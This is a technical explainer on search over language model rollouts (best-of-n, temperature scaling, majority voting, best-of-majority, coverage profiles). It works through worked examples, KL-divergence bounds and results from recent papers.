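# Search over language model rollouts compared with direct next-token prediction: best-of-n, lookahead, particle methods and tree search

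## Next-token sampling, rollouts and what a search aims for

A language model is a program that reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The usual way to get an answer from it is to choose one token, append it to the text, run the model again on the longer text, and repeat until an end marker is chosen. This method, called direct generation, is fast and simple, but it doesn't revise tokens it has already written.

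Search methods use more computation on each question to reduce the errors that direct generation makes. They have the same model write several complete or partial continuations, then rate them and use the ratings to decide what to return or where to continue. A rollout is a continuation sampled from the model, usually to the end of the answer. The model that writes the rollouts is the base model, which papers also call the reference policy or the proposal. A scorer is anything that rates complete or partial answers.

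### From next-token probabilities to whole answers

Let x be the question and y = (y₁, y₂, …) an answer of H tokens. The model's probability for the whole answer is a product of H next-token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The length H is called the horizon. In methods that work in blocks of tokens, such as the lines of a proof, H counts blocks. The product is easy to compute for any one answer, but there are far too many answers to compare them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens.

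Plain sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, points out that this is mathematically the same as drawing a whole answer from π. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position. Temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. As τ falls to 0 this becomes greedy decoding, at τ = 1 it is plain sampling, and as τ grows without bound every token becomes equally likely (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). No positive temperature removes a token altogether, even an absurd one, whereas top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each position.

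*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives greedy decoding and temperature sampling from one objective. At each position, both methods use the distribution over next tokens that maximises the expected model score plus τ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Setting τ = 0 puts all the probability on the highest-scoring token, which is greedy decoding, and a positive τ gives temperature sampling. The objective covers one position at a time and does not include a token's effect on the text that follows.

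### A two-step example

Suppose a model writes an answer in two steps. The first step is A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A, the model ends with A1 (0.4), A2 (0.3) or A3 (0.3). After B, it ends with B1 (0.9) or B2 (0.1). Only A2 and B1 are correct.

| Answer | Probability under the base model | Correct | Probability at temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | no | 0.326 |
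| A2 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | yes | 0.183 |
| A3 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | no | 0.183 |
| B1 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | yes | 0.304 |
| B2 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | no | 0.004 |

Greedy decoding picks A and then A1, which is wrong. A1 is also not the most likely answer, since its probability is 0.24 and B1's is 0.36. Plain sampling gives a correct answer 54% of the time (0.18 + 0.36).

The standard measure of the benefit of repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Here it is 1 − 0.46ᵏ, which gives 79% for two samples and 96% for four. Pass@k is an upper limit on what selection can achieve, because a user who needs one answer still has to pick a correct one from the k samples. It also depends on coverage, the probability that the base model assigns to good answers.

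Lowering the temperature reduces the success rate. At τ = 1/2, the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692, and the success rate falls to 48.7%. It approaches zero as τ approaches 0. Temperatures above 1 move probability from A to B, but also from B1 to B2, and no temperature raises the success rate above 54%.

Lowering the temperature raises each next-token probability to a power, which never changes their order, so it can only favour the likelier first step, A, further. A leads B by 0.6 to 0.4 in total probability, but A's share is split among three middling endings, while nearly all of B's goes to one. Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that temperature sampling and sharpening whole answers give different distributions. Temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token and then applies the power, whereas sharpening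 whole answers applies the power to each answer and then adds. An earlier paper, *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023), had called the per-token version "myopic" and noted that even at temperature zero it need not return the likeliest sequence.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) constructs a two-token case in which lowering the per-token temperature over a certain range makes the output more varied, because it makes the model more likely to choose the first token with the less certain continuation. Per-token scaling is still used because it takes almost no extra compute, while exact temperature scaling of whole sequences is intractable.

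### Scorers and values

In the example, it would help to know how A and B each tend to turn out before choosing between them. That requires a scorer. An exact checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, is never wrong about correctness. A reward model is a neural network trained to rate complete answers, and it can be wrong. A process reward model is a neural network trained to rate partial answers.

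The value of a partial answer is the expected final score if the base model continues from there. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the values in the example are V(A) = 0.3 and V(B) = 0.9. The value of a partial answer also equals the average of the values one step later, weighted by the model's probabilities. At the start, this average is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is the success rate of plain sampling.

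A value depends on both the base model and the scorer, so it does not measure how good a step is in itself. A may be a sound first step, and its value would be 1 under a model that always finished it with A2. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly distinguishes the value of a reasoning trace so far from the immediate reward for a single step.

A search can estimate the value of a partial answer directly by having the model finish it several times and averaging the scores. Ten rollouts from A would typically give an estimate within 0.15 of the true value, 0.3. Ten from each branch would almost always rank B above A because the gap is so wide. When two options differ by only a percentage point, the same method needs thousands of rollouts.

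### The best answer, or a sample from a target

Search methods pursue one of two aims. One is to find the single answer with the highest score. The other is to draw answers at random from a reweighted version of the base distribution, the target distribution:

π∗(y) = π(y) · score(y) / Z

Here the score is never negative, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example Z is 0.54, so A2 has probability 0.18/0.54 = 0.333, B1 has probability 0.667, and the wrong answers have probability 0. A2 and B1 are equally good for a method that maximises correctness, so it may return the same one every time, whereas a method that samples from the target returns A2 a third of the time. This difference matters to someone who wants several different solutions, or training data that preserves the model's variety.

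Many reward models give a grade r(y) on an open scale, which may be negative. The usual choice is then score(y) = exp(r(y)/β). A small β puts nearly all the weight on the highest grades, while a large one leaves the base model almost as it was. This form has a justification that Welleck and colleagues set out: among all distributions q over answers, the target is the one that maximises the expected grade minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

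KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / π(y) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. When the score is either 1 or 0, the divergence of the target from the base model equals −ln of the base model's success rate. This is 0.62 nats in the example, and 6.9 nats for a question that the model gets right once in a thousand attempts. The measure is asymmetric, and the divergence of the base model from the target is infinite because the base model sometimes produces answers that the target excludes.

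This target is defined over whole answers, but values make it possible to sample from it one step at a time. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) shows that the ideal weight for a partial answer is its value, meaning its expected future score. The target's probability for a next step is therefore proportional to the base model's probability times the value of the text with that step added. For A this is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and for B it is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so B should come first with probability 0.667, as before. Anyone who knew the exact values could sample from the target in one left-to-right pass, without search. But an exact value requires a sum over all possible continuations, which is infeasible to compute for long answers.

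The best method of direct generation also depends on the user's aim. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, assumed a model that had learned the true next-token probabilities perfectly. Plain sampling then reproduces the true distribution of answers, which suits creative writing. For finding the single likeliest answer, greedy decoding and lookahead over a fixed number of tokens work for some distributions and fail for others. They also proved that no decoder running in time polynomial in the answer's length can find it for every distribution. In the hard case, the model gives every token equal probability everywhere, and a decoder that sees only next-token probabilities must check essentially every sequence to be sure that none is likelier than the rest. Search therefore has no general guarantee of success and must rely on good answers being reasonably likely or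 on a scorer that guides it towards them.

### What distinguishes one method from another

Three choices separate the methods: what the base model draws, what scores the draws, and what the method does with the scores.

Each draw can be a whole answer, a block of tokens or a single token. Smaller units allow earlier correction but require more branches and more calls to the scorer. The score can come from an exact checker, a learned model, further rollouts or the base model's own probabilities.

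A method can use the scores to select, reweight or resample. In the example, selecting might mean drawing four whole answers and returning one that passes the checker. Reweighting means multiplying the probabilities of A and B by 0.3 and 0.9 before choosing between them. A resampling method works on many partial answers at once. Suppose it has ten, six at A and four at B. Their total weights are 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The method draws ten replacements in proportion to weight, so about three will be at A and seven at B, and each continues from there.

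### From beam search and backgammon to language models

The oldest of these techniques in language processing is beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the K most probable at each step. With K = 2 it solves the example, because both A and B survive the first step and B1 scores highest at the second. Beam search was a standard decoder in machine translation for years, but it scores answers by the model's own probability, which turned out to be a poor objective. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used an exact search to find the most probable translation of every sentence in an English–German test set. Beam search had missed the optimum for most sentences, even with K = 100. For more than half of the test sentences, the optimum was the empty string, so beam search had worked partly because it failed to find the most probable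 translation.

Later models are different, but with any model the most likely sequence can be unlike a typical one, which is a reason to distrust it. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which looks nothing like a typical run.

Rollouts come from games. Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, used the word for a game that a program plays out from a given position to the end. The program played many such games for each legal move, making every decision with its existing evaluation function, and then chose the move with the most wins. Tesauro and Galperin (2025) measured the gain from rollouts in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a paper from the 1990s that went online only in 2025. A simple linear network lost 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, a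 very strong neural-network player of the time, but only 0.01 when it chose its moves by rollouts.

Candidate moves often differed by only about 0.01 points, so telling them apart took 10,000 or more games per candidate. Even after the program dropped unpromising moves early, it needed about five seconds to choose each move on 32 processors. For slower and stronger networks, the two researchers cut each rollout off after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's own estimate of the position reached, which reduced the computation by at least a factor of ten. Galperin had already identified the main risk, which is that if the evaluation function systematically fails to account for some strategy, rollouts that rely on it will miss that strategy too.

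Monte Carlo tree search, named in 2006, made better use of the games by playing more of them from moves that had done well so far, while still exploring moves it had rarely tried. AlphaGo combined it with neural networks and in 2015 became the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. Its successor, AlphaZero, replaced the played-out games with a neural network's estimate of a position's value.

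Researchers applied these ideas to language models once the models could write out their reasoning. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) traces this development, starting with chain-of-thought prompting, which had the model produce intermediate steps. Self-consistency then sampled many such chains and took a majority vote on the final answer. Tree of Thoughts branched at the steps themselves, with the model rating its own partial solutions and backtracking from weak ones.

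Text is easier to search than backgammon in one respect, because there are no dice or opponent and appending a step to a text always gives the same new text. But most questions put to a language model have no equivalent of the rules that determine who won a board game. According to Wei and colleagues, tree search works best when something reliable can check the final answer, such as a numeric checker in mathematics or unit tests in programming.

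## Best-of-n sampling: several complete answers and one choice

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest search, draws n complete answers independently from the base model, scores each and returns the highest-scoring one. It requires only the ability to sample from the model and score the results, so it also works when the model's next-token probabilities are hidden from the user. It takes n times as much generation as a single answer, plus n calls to the scorer, although the samples can be drawn in parallel.

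### What best-of-n does to the base distribution

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the probability that best-of-n returns a particular answer y. Let F(y) be the probability that one sample from the base model scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n samples score at most as high as y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all n score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two answers have the same score, the method returns y exactly when the first of these events happens and the second doesn't:

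π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

This formula depends only on the ranking of the answers, not on the gaps between their scores. In the two-step example, the correct answers are A2 (probability 0.18) and B1 (0.36). If a reward model ranks B1 first, A2 second and the wrong answers below them, best-of-4 returns B1 with probability 1 − 0.64⁴ = 0.832 and A2 with probability 0.64⁴ − 0.46⁴ = 0.123. A2 is then less likely than under the base model, even if its score is only slightly below B1's.

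An exact checker gives A2 and B1 the same score. The formula then gives the probability of returning one or the other, which is pass@4, or 1 − 0.46⁴ ≈ 0.955. If the method breaks ties at random, B1 gets two thirds of this probability and A2 one third, the same proportions as in the base model.

### How far the answers move, and how often they win

Researchers often want to know how far a method has moved the model's output from the base distribution, because a small KL divergence suggests that the model has kept its other abilities. For best-of-n, many papers quoted a simple formula:

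KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from replacing each score with its rank on a scale from 0 to 1, so that samples from the base model fall evenly along the scale. The highest of n such ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at u, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. For n = 16, the result is 2.7726 − 0.9375 ≈ 1.84 nats. Doubling n adds at most about 0.69 nats, and the increase approaches that limit as n grows.

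Treating ranks as a smooth scale implies that the same answer never comes up twice. Real models do repeat answers, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-16 returns the better one almost every time, so the true divergence is 0.69 nats. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2 for any n, while the formula grows without limit. In the two-step example with an exact checker, best-of-4 has a true divergence of 0.44 nats. The formula gives 0.64, which is more than the 0.62 nats between the base model and the target distribution.

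The bound is close to the true value when every answer is improbable. If no answer has a base probability above δ, the bound is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.05 nats for n = 16 and δ = 1/10,000. Most long answers are improbable enough, but short factual ones aren't. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the bound was well off at n ≈ 20. Once n is much larger than one over the base probability of the top-scoring answer, the error keeps growing with the logarithm of n. Published curves that plot reward against this bound therefore make best-of-n look worse than it is, because they overstate how far it shifted from the base model to reach a given reward.

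The win rate is the probability that a best-of-n answer scores higher than a fresh sample from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. Without ties, each of the n + 1 samples (the n candidates and the fresh one) is equally likely to score highest, so the best-of-n answer wins with probability n/(n + 1). That is 94.1% for n = 16 and 99.0% for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues proved that this too is an upper bound, because ties reduce the win rate. In their two-answer example the win rate never exceeds 75%, and in the two-step example with an exact checker and n = 4 it is 70.8%, against a bound of 80%. The win rate is measured with the same scorer that is used to pick the answer, so if the scorer is flawed, a larger n can raise the win rate while the answers get worse.

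Rewind-and-repeat, a variant of best-of-n, draws one answer at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a fraction w of base samples reaches it, the method needs 1/w samples on average, diverges from the base model by ln(1/w) nats and has a win rate of 1 − w/2. With w = 1/16, it averages 16 samples, with a win rate of 96.9% and a divergence of 2.77 nats. This is a higher win rate than best-of-16 achieves with the same average compute, but also a larger divergence. At best-of-16's divergence of 1.84 nats, rewind-and-repeat would have a win rate of only about 92%. With an exact checker, it samples exactly from the target distribution, and in the two-step example it needs fewer than two draws on average. However, it may run for a very long time on a question the model almost never gets right.

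### The link with reinforcement learning

Developers also use reward models to train the base model. KL-regularised reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward r(y) minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The same objective defines the target distribution for graded answers, so the best possible result of training is that target, which papers often call the tilted distribution. In experiments, best-of-n often matched or beat the trained models at a given divergence, even though it has no β and uses only the ranking of the rewards.

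Yang, Salamatian and colleagues offered an explanation in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024). They considered answers of m tokens, allowed a divergence of δ nats per token, and set n = exp(mδ). As m grows, the divergence between the best-of-n and tilted distributions, divided by m, goes to zero. The proof assumes that the model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of separate token scores. Real language models and reward models do not meet these assumptions, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge are strong.

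The required n also grows exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer needs e¹⁰, or about 22,000, samples. Because the theorem concerns the divergence per token, the two distributions over whole answers can still differ considerably. However, in numerical checks outside the theorem, Yang and colleagues found that for random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the total divergence between the two methods stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it could be much larger but stayed below 0.5 nats.

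At a fixed n, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cautions, best-of-n need not approximate the tilted distribution at all. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a small change that brings it closer. The method draws n answers as before, but then picks one of them at random with probability

P(choose yᵢ) = exp(r(yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r(yⱼ)/β)

As β falls to zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as β grows, it becomes a single draw from the base model. For values in between, the n samples approximate the base distribution, and the random choice among them applies the tilt. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilted distribution from the method's output is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no analysis can prove a faster rate in general.

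The bound's constant matters as much as its rate. With β = 0.5 and n = 16, the bound is only 0.09 nats. With β = 0.1, sinh²(1/(2β)) is about 5,500, so a bound of 0.1 nats requires about 55,000 samples. A small β requires more samples because it concentrates the target on the very best answers, which the method can return only if it has drawn them.

The same paper gives an example with three possible answers in which ordinary best-of-n falls short of the best attainable trade-off between reward and divergence until n reaches about 50. The soft version comes close to that trade-off at every n, because β can be adjusted as well as n. This is useful to someone who wants varied answers in the right proportions or has reason to distrust the top score, but not to someone who has an exact checker and wants one correct answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that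 soft selection reduced the loss caused by a flawed reward in a toy model.

Best-of-n uses extra compute on every question, whereas reinforcement learning uses it only during training. Developers can also avoid the repeated computation by training a model to imitate best-of-n's output.

### Voting when there is no scorer

Majority voting, or self-consistency, needs no scorer. It samples n answers, extracts the final result of each, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, and returns the most common one, even if it has less than half the votes. The method treats agreement as evidence of correctness, which makes sense when sound reasoning leads to one result and mistakes lead to many different ones. Suppose A2 and B1 in the two-step example end in the same number, and each wrong answer ends in a different number. The correct number then gets 54% of the votes on average, and the most common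 wrong number gets 24%.

The number of votes needed to identify the most common result depends on the margin γ, the difference in probability between that result and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with m possible results, n votes return the most common one with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)·exp(−nγ²/2). For ten possible results, the guarantee reaches 95% at 116 votes if the margin is 0.3, and at 1,039 votes if it is 0.1. Far fewer votes usually suffice because the bound is cautious, but smaller margins still require more votes.

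Adding votes makes the most common result more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most common result. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong result 40% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time, with the rest scattered. One sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost never right. Best-of-16 with an exact checker would nearly always succeed, because the 16 samples include the correct result with probability 99.7%.

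*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that voting accuracy over a whole benchmark levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common result is correct. Bay and Yearick measured this on 500 competition-style problems, with 256 stored answers to each from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024. About 27% of single answers were correct. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 samples and barely improved it after that, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose to 88%. The correct result had more than half of the model's probability on only 20% of the problems, so most of the problems that voting got right were ones the model usually got wrong, but with its wrong answers split among many different results.

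*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample on each problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one small model and 65.7% for another. Average accuracy need not have fallen, because voting can gain more on one problem than it loses on another. For example, it might raise accuracy from 60% to 100% on one problem while lowering it from 20% to zero on another. It would be useful to tell the two kinds of problem apart with little computation, but neither the level of agreement among the votes nor the model's uncertainty about its next tokens could distinguish them.

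Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, affect voting in two opposing ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on and off with everything else unchanged. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to coincide, which hurts voting because voting relies on errors being scattered. On one mathematics benchmark, the probability for the larger model rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. On that mathematics benchmark the two effects roughly cancelled, and a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors that a single sample made, with or without reasoning.

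### Weighted votes and best-of-majority

A weighted vote gives each sample a weight that increases with its score, adds up the weights of samples with the same answer, and picks the answer with the largest total. A single wrong sample with an unusually high score rarely outweighs a large group that agrees on another answer. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) gives this as the reason a confidence signal can work well as a voting weight but badly for choosing the single highest-scoring answer.

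Even with perfect scores, weighted voting can choose a common mediocre answer over a rare better one. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proved this with cases in which wrong answers earn partial credit. Suppose the best answer has score 1 and probability 0.1, and a mediocre one has score 0.5 and probability 0.3. Weighting by score gives them expected totals of 0.10 and 0.15 per sample, so the mediocre answer wins, and more samples make that more certain. Best-of-n with the same scores would return the best answer if it appeared even once in the sample. The problem disappears when wrong answers get a weight of exactly zero, as they can with an exact checker.

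Weighting votes by the model's own confidence has worked poorly in recent tests. Althoubi tried seven such schemes with eight models on five benchmarks, using eight samples per problem. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, so weighting could rarely help. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer indicated a correct answer when reasoning was off but an error when it was on.

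Di and colleagues propose best-of-majority, which filters answers by frequency. It draws n answers, groups the equivalent ones, discards every group whose share of the sample is below a threshold α, and returns the k remaining answers with the highest rewards. A k above 1 suits tasks that accept several attempts. The rationale for the filter is that a reward model was trained on few examples of the answers that the base model rarely writes, so its scores for them are the least trustworthy.

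The method has a guaranteed bound on its expected shortfall, which is how far the best of the k returned answers falls below the best possible answer in true quality. Let C be one over the base probability of the best answer, and ε² the reward model's mean squared error on samples from the base model. With α = 3/(4C) and at least 16·C·ln(kC/ε²) samples, the expected shortfall is at most the reward model's error on the best answer plus a constant times √(Cε²/k). No method can improve on this bound in the worst case, except in the constant. The bound doesn't get worse as n grows, unlike the corresponding worst-case result for best-of-n.

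However, the guarantee requires about 2,400 samples to return one answer if the best answer has a base probability of 5% and ε is 0.1. The right threshold also depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. If α is too high, the filter discards the correct answer.

In practice, Di and colleagues set α by hand. They tested Qwen3-4B with a 7-billion-parameter reward model on AIME competition problems, using between 100 and 2,000 samples. From 200 samples upwards, best-of-majority outperformed both voting and best-of-n. Best-of-n tended to get worse as n grew, and voting scored low at every n. On easier grade-school problems, best-of-majority outperformed best-of-n only for small k.

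### Votes and scores head to head

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives an unusually direct comparison of selection methods, because all of them were applied to the same stored rollouts. The rollouts came from Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model that searches for documents over many turns, answering questions from the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus. One score measured how well the retrieved documents supported a rollout's answer, and the other measured the model's confidence. A single rollout was right 58.9% of the time. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, with two or more rollouts.

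| Rollouts | Plain vote | Highest confidence | Vote weighted by confidence | Highest grounding score | Vote weighted by grounding | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.9 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 70.1 |
| 4 | 64.3 | 61.5 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 79.7 |
| 8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 86.7 |

A plain vote gains nothing from a second rollout, because the two either agree or tie. With eight rollouts, using each score to weight the votes was more accurate than choosing by that score alone. Picking the most confident rollout was less accurate with eight rollouts than with four, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer with high confidence. The quality of the score also mattered. Choosing by the grounding score alone was more accurate than the plain vote at every size above one. The best method's accuracy was still almost 13 percentage points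 below the share of questions with at least one correct rollout.

*Compare to Correct* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on recent mathematics competitions and found that best-of-n and voting tend to fail on different problems. When a vote weighted by a process reward model also used pairwise comparisons between answers, average accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 35.5%.

Voting also depends on recognising when two answers are the same. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) sampled several candidates for each action a model took on websites and chose between them by vote. On one benchmark, success rose from 38.8% with one candidate to 43.2% with ten, and twenty brought no further gain. On another, it fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote. Voting on essays and stories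 is harder still, since no two are alike, so a scorer is the natural choice. *StoryAlign* (2026) generated 16 stories for each of about 100 premises and used reward models to pick one. Its own 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the worse story in fewer than 30% of head-to-head comparisons with other reward models.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured how much a better selector could improve on majority voting in mathematics with current open models. They took 16 answers to each of 150 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. Voting was right 69.6%, 81.3% and 84.2% of the time respectively, or 78.4% on average. The 16 answers included a correct one in 87.7% of cases, so a perfect selector would have added only about nine percentage points.

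Part of that gap was hard to close. When a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, chose among the weakest model's five most common answers, it beat that model's vote by 4.9 points on one set of questions but did 1.1 points worse than the vote on another. Having each model write eight programs to compute the answer, and replacing the vote only when at least six of them agreed on a different answer, gave a more dependable gain. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and changed no correct votes to wrong answers. Unlike any selector, the programs could produce answers that were missing from the original sample. When the vote was wrong, Ma and Zhang found the correct answer among the 16 samples only 43% of the time.

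## What the base model must already be able to produce

In the other 57% of those cases, none of the 16 samples was correct, so no way of choosing among them would have helped. Search can only return what the base model generates, so the model must give good answers enough probability for them to appear within the budget.

### How many samples a correct answer takes

If one sample is correct with probability p, the first correct answer takes 1/p samples on average. The chance that at least one of k samples is correct (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so reaching 95% takes about 3/p samples. For p = 1%, that means 100 samples on average and 299 for a 95% chance. If p is zero, no number of samples will produce a correct answer.

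Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model that gives every sequence some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. This doesn't help when the probability of sampling a correct solution is 10⁻³⁰. Top-k sampling also reduces some probabilities to exactly zero. With k = 20, the model can never produce a solution that needs a token outside the top 20 at any position.

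A model that fails a problem in every sample may still be able to solve it. With 95% confidence, n failures rule out only success rates above about 3/n when n is large, and six failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) tested this with four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on three reasoning benchmarks. Among the problems that none of six random samples solved, six reasoning chains produced without random sampling solved between 10% and 29%, using the same compute.

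To estimate pass@k for a problem, evaluators draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the share of k-sample subsets that contain no correct answer. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 77.8%. Using the observed success rate of 20% as p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 67.2%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The subset formula is unbiased (right on average) for every k up to n. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

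### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a more general measure of what a model can produce. Let π be the base model and π∗ a distribution of answers worth finding, such as the target distribution. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = probability that π∗(y)/π(y) ≥ N, for y drawn from π∗

A ratio of N means that π∗ produces the answer N times as often as the base model does. Cov_N is the share of desired answers whose ratio is at least N, so lower is better, despite the name.

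If π∗ is the base model restricted to correct answers, every correct answer to a question has the same ratio, 1/p, where p is the base model's success rate on that question. In the two-step example this is 1/0.54 = 1.85, so Cov_N is 1 for N up to 1.85 and 0 above that. Over a set of questions, Cov_N is the share of questions with a success rate of 1/N or less.

With a correct score, a good coverage profile is enough for best-of-n. Suppose Cov_M is at most one half for some M. The answers with a ratio below M then make up at least half of π∗, and the base model gives them a total probability of at least 1/(2M). If they are all correct, the probability that 2M·ln(1/ε) samples include none of them is at most ε. For M = 100 and ε = 1%, that is about 920 samples. The general result also covers graded scores and bounds the expected shortfall relative to π∗ by Cov_M + ε.

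Good coverage is also necessary, in a worst-case sense. Suppose the only correct answers are those with a ratio of at least 2N. The base model gives them at most 1/(2N) of the probability that π∗ does, so N samples find one at most half as often as a single draw from π∗. The shortfall is therefore at least half of Cov₂ₙ, the coverage profile at 2N. A task with many other correct answers might still be easy. Where only the final result matters, the relevant ratio compares the probabilities of final results, each summed over all the reasoning that leads to it. Chen and colleagues note that this answer-level coverage is never worse than coverage of whole texts and can be better.

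Many papers use a single number, a coverage coefficient, instead of the whole profile. It is either the largest ratio or the average ratio under π∗. Suppose that 99.9% of π∗ has a ratio of 2 and the remaining 0.1% has a ratio of 1,000. The largest ratio is 1,000, the average is about 3, and Cov₁₀ is only 0.001. The largest ratio exaggerates the difficulty if missing a few answers is acceptable. The average gives a cautious bound, because Cov_N is at most the average divided by N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that when the scorer is flawed, the best achievable quality depends on both this average and the scorer's error.

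### From KL divergence to a sample budget

Developers cannot usually compute these ratios, because they do not know π∗. What they can track is the training loss, the average of −ln π(y) over the training text. Apart from a constant, this equals the KL divergence of the data distribution from the model. With the data distribution as π∗, Chen and colleagues proved that for N above e ≈ 2.72

Cov_N ≤ KL(π∗ ‖ π) / ln(N/e)

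To derive the bound, let R = π∗(y)/π(y), so that the KL divergence is the average of ln R under π∗. Because ln R is negative for answers that the model overweights, these answers can cancel large values of ln R in the average. The proof therefore uses g(R) = ln R − 1 + 1/R, which is never negative and increases once R exceeds 1. The average of 1/R under π∗ is at most 1, so the average of g(R) is at most the KL divergence. Whenever R is at least N, g(R) is at least g(N), so Cov_N · g(N) cannot exceed the KL divergence. The bound follows because g(N) is greater than ln N − 1, which equals ln(N/e).

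This bound requires N = e · exp(KL/ε) to guarantee that Cov_N is at most ε. For a divergence of 2 nats and ε = 10%, N is e²¹, or about 1.3 billion. For ε = 5%, it is e⁴¹, or about 6 × 10¹⁷. The bound is almost tight for the worst-case model, which underweights one rare answer by a factor of N and fits everything else.

The bound requires more samples for longer answers, because the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and with ε = 10%, the required N would be e¹⁰¹. If the bound described typical behaviour, best-of-n would be impractical for long answers.

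### What next-token training provides

Chen and colleagues' main result is that next-token training can give good coverage even when the KL divergence is huge. A few sequences with enormous ratios can dominate the KL divergence, but coverage depends only on how much of the data those sequences make up.

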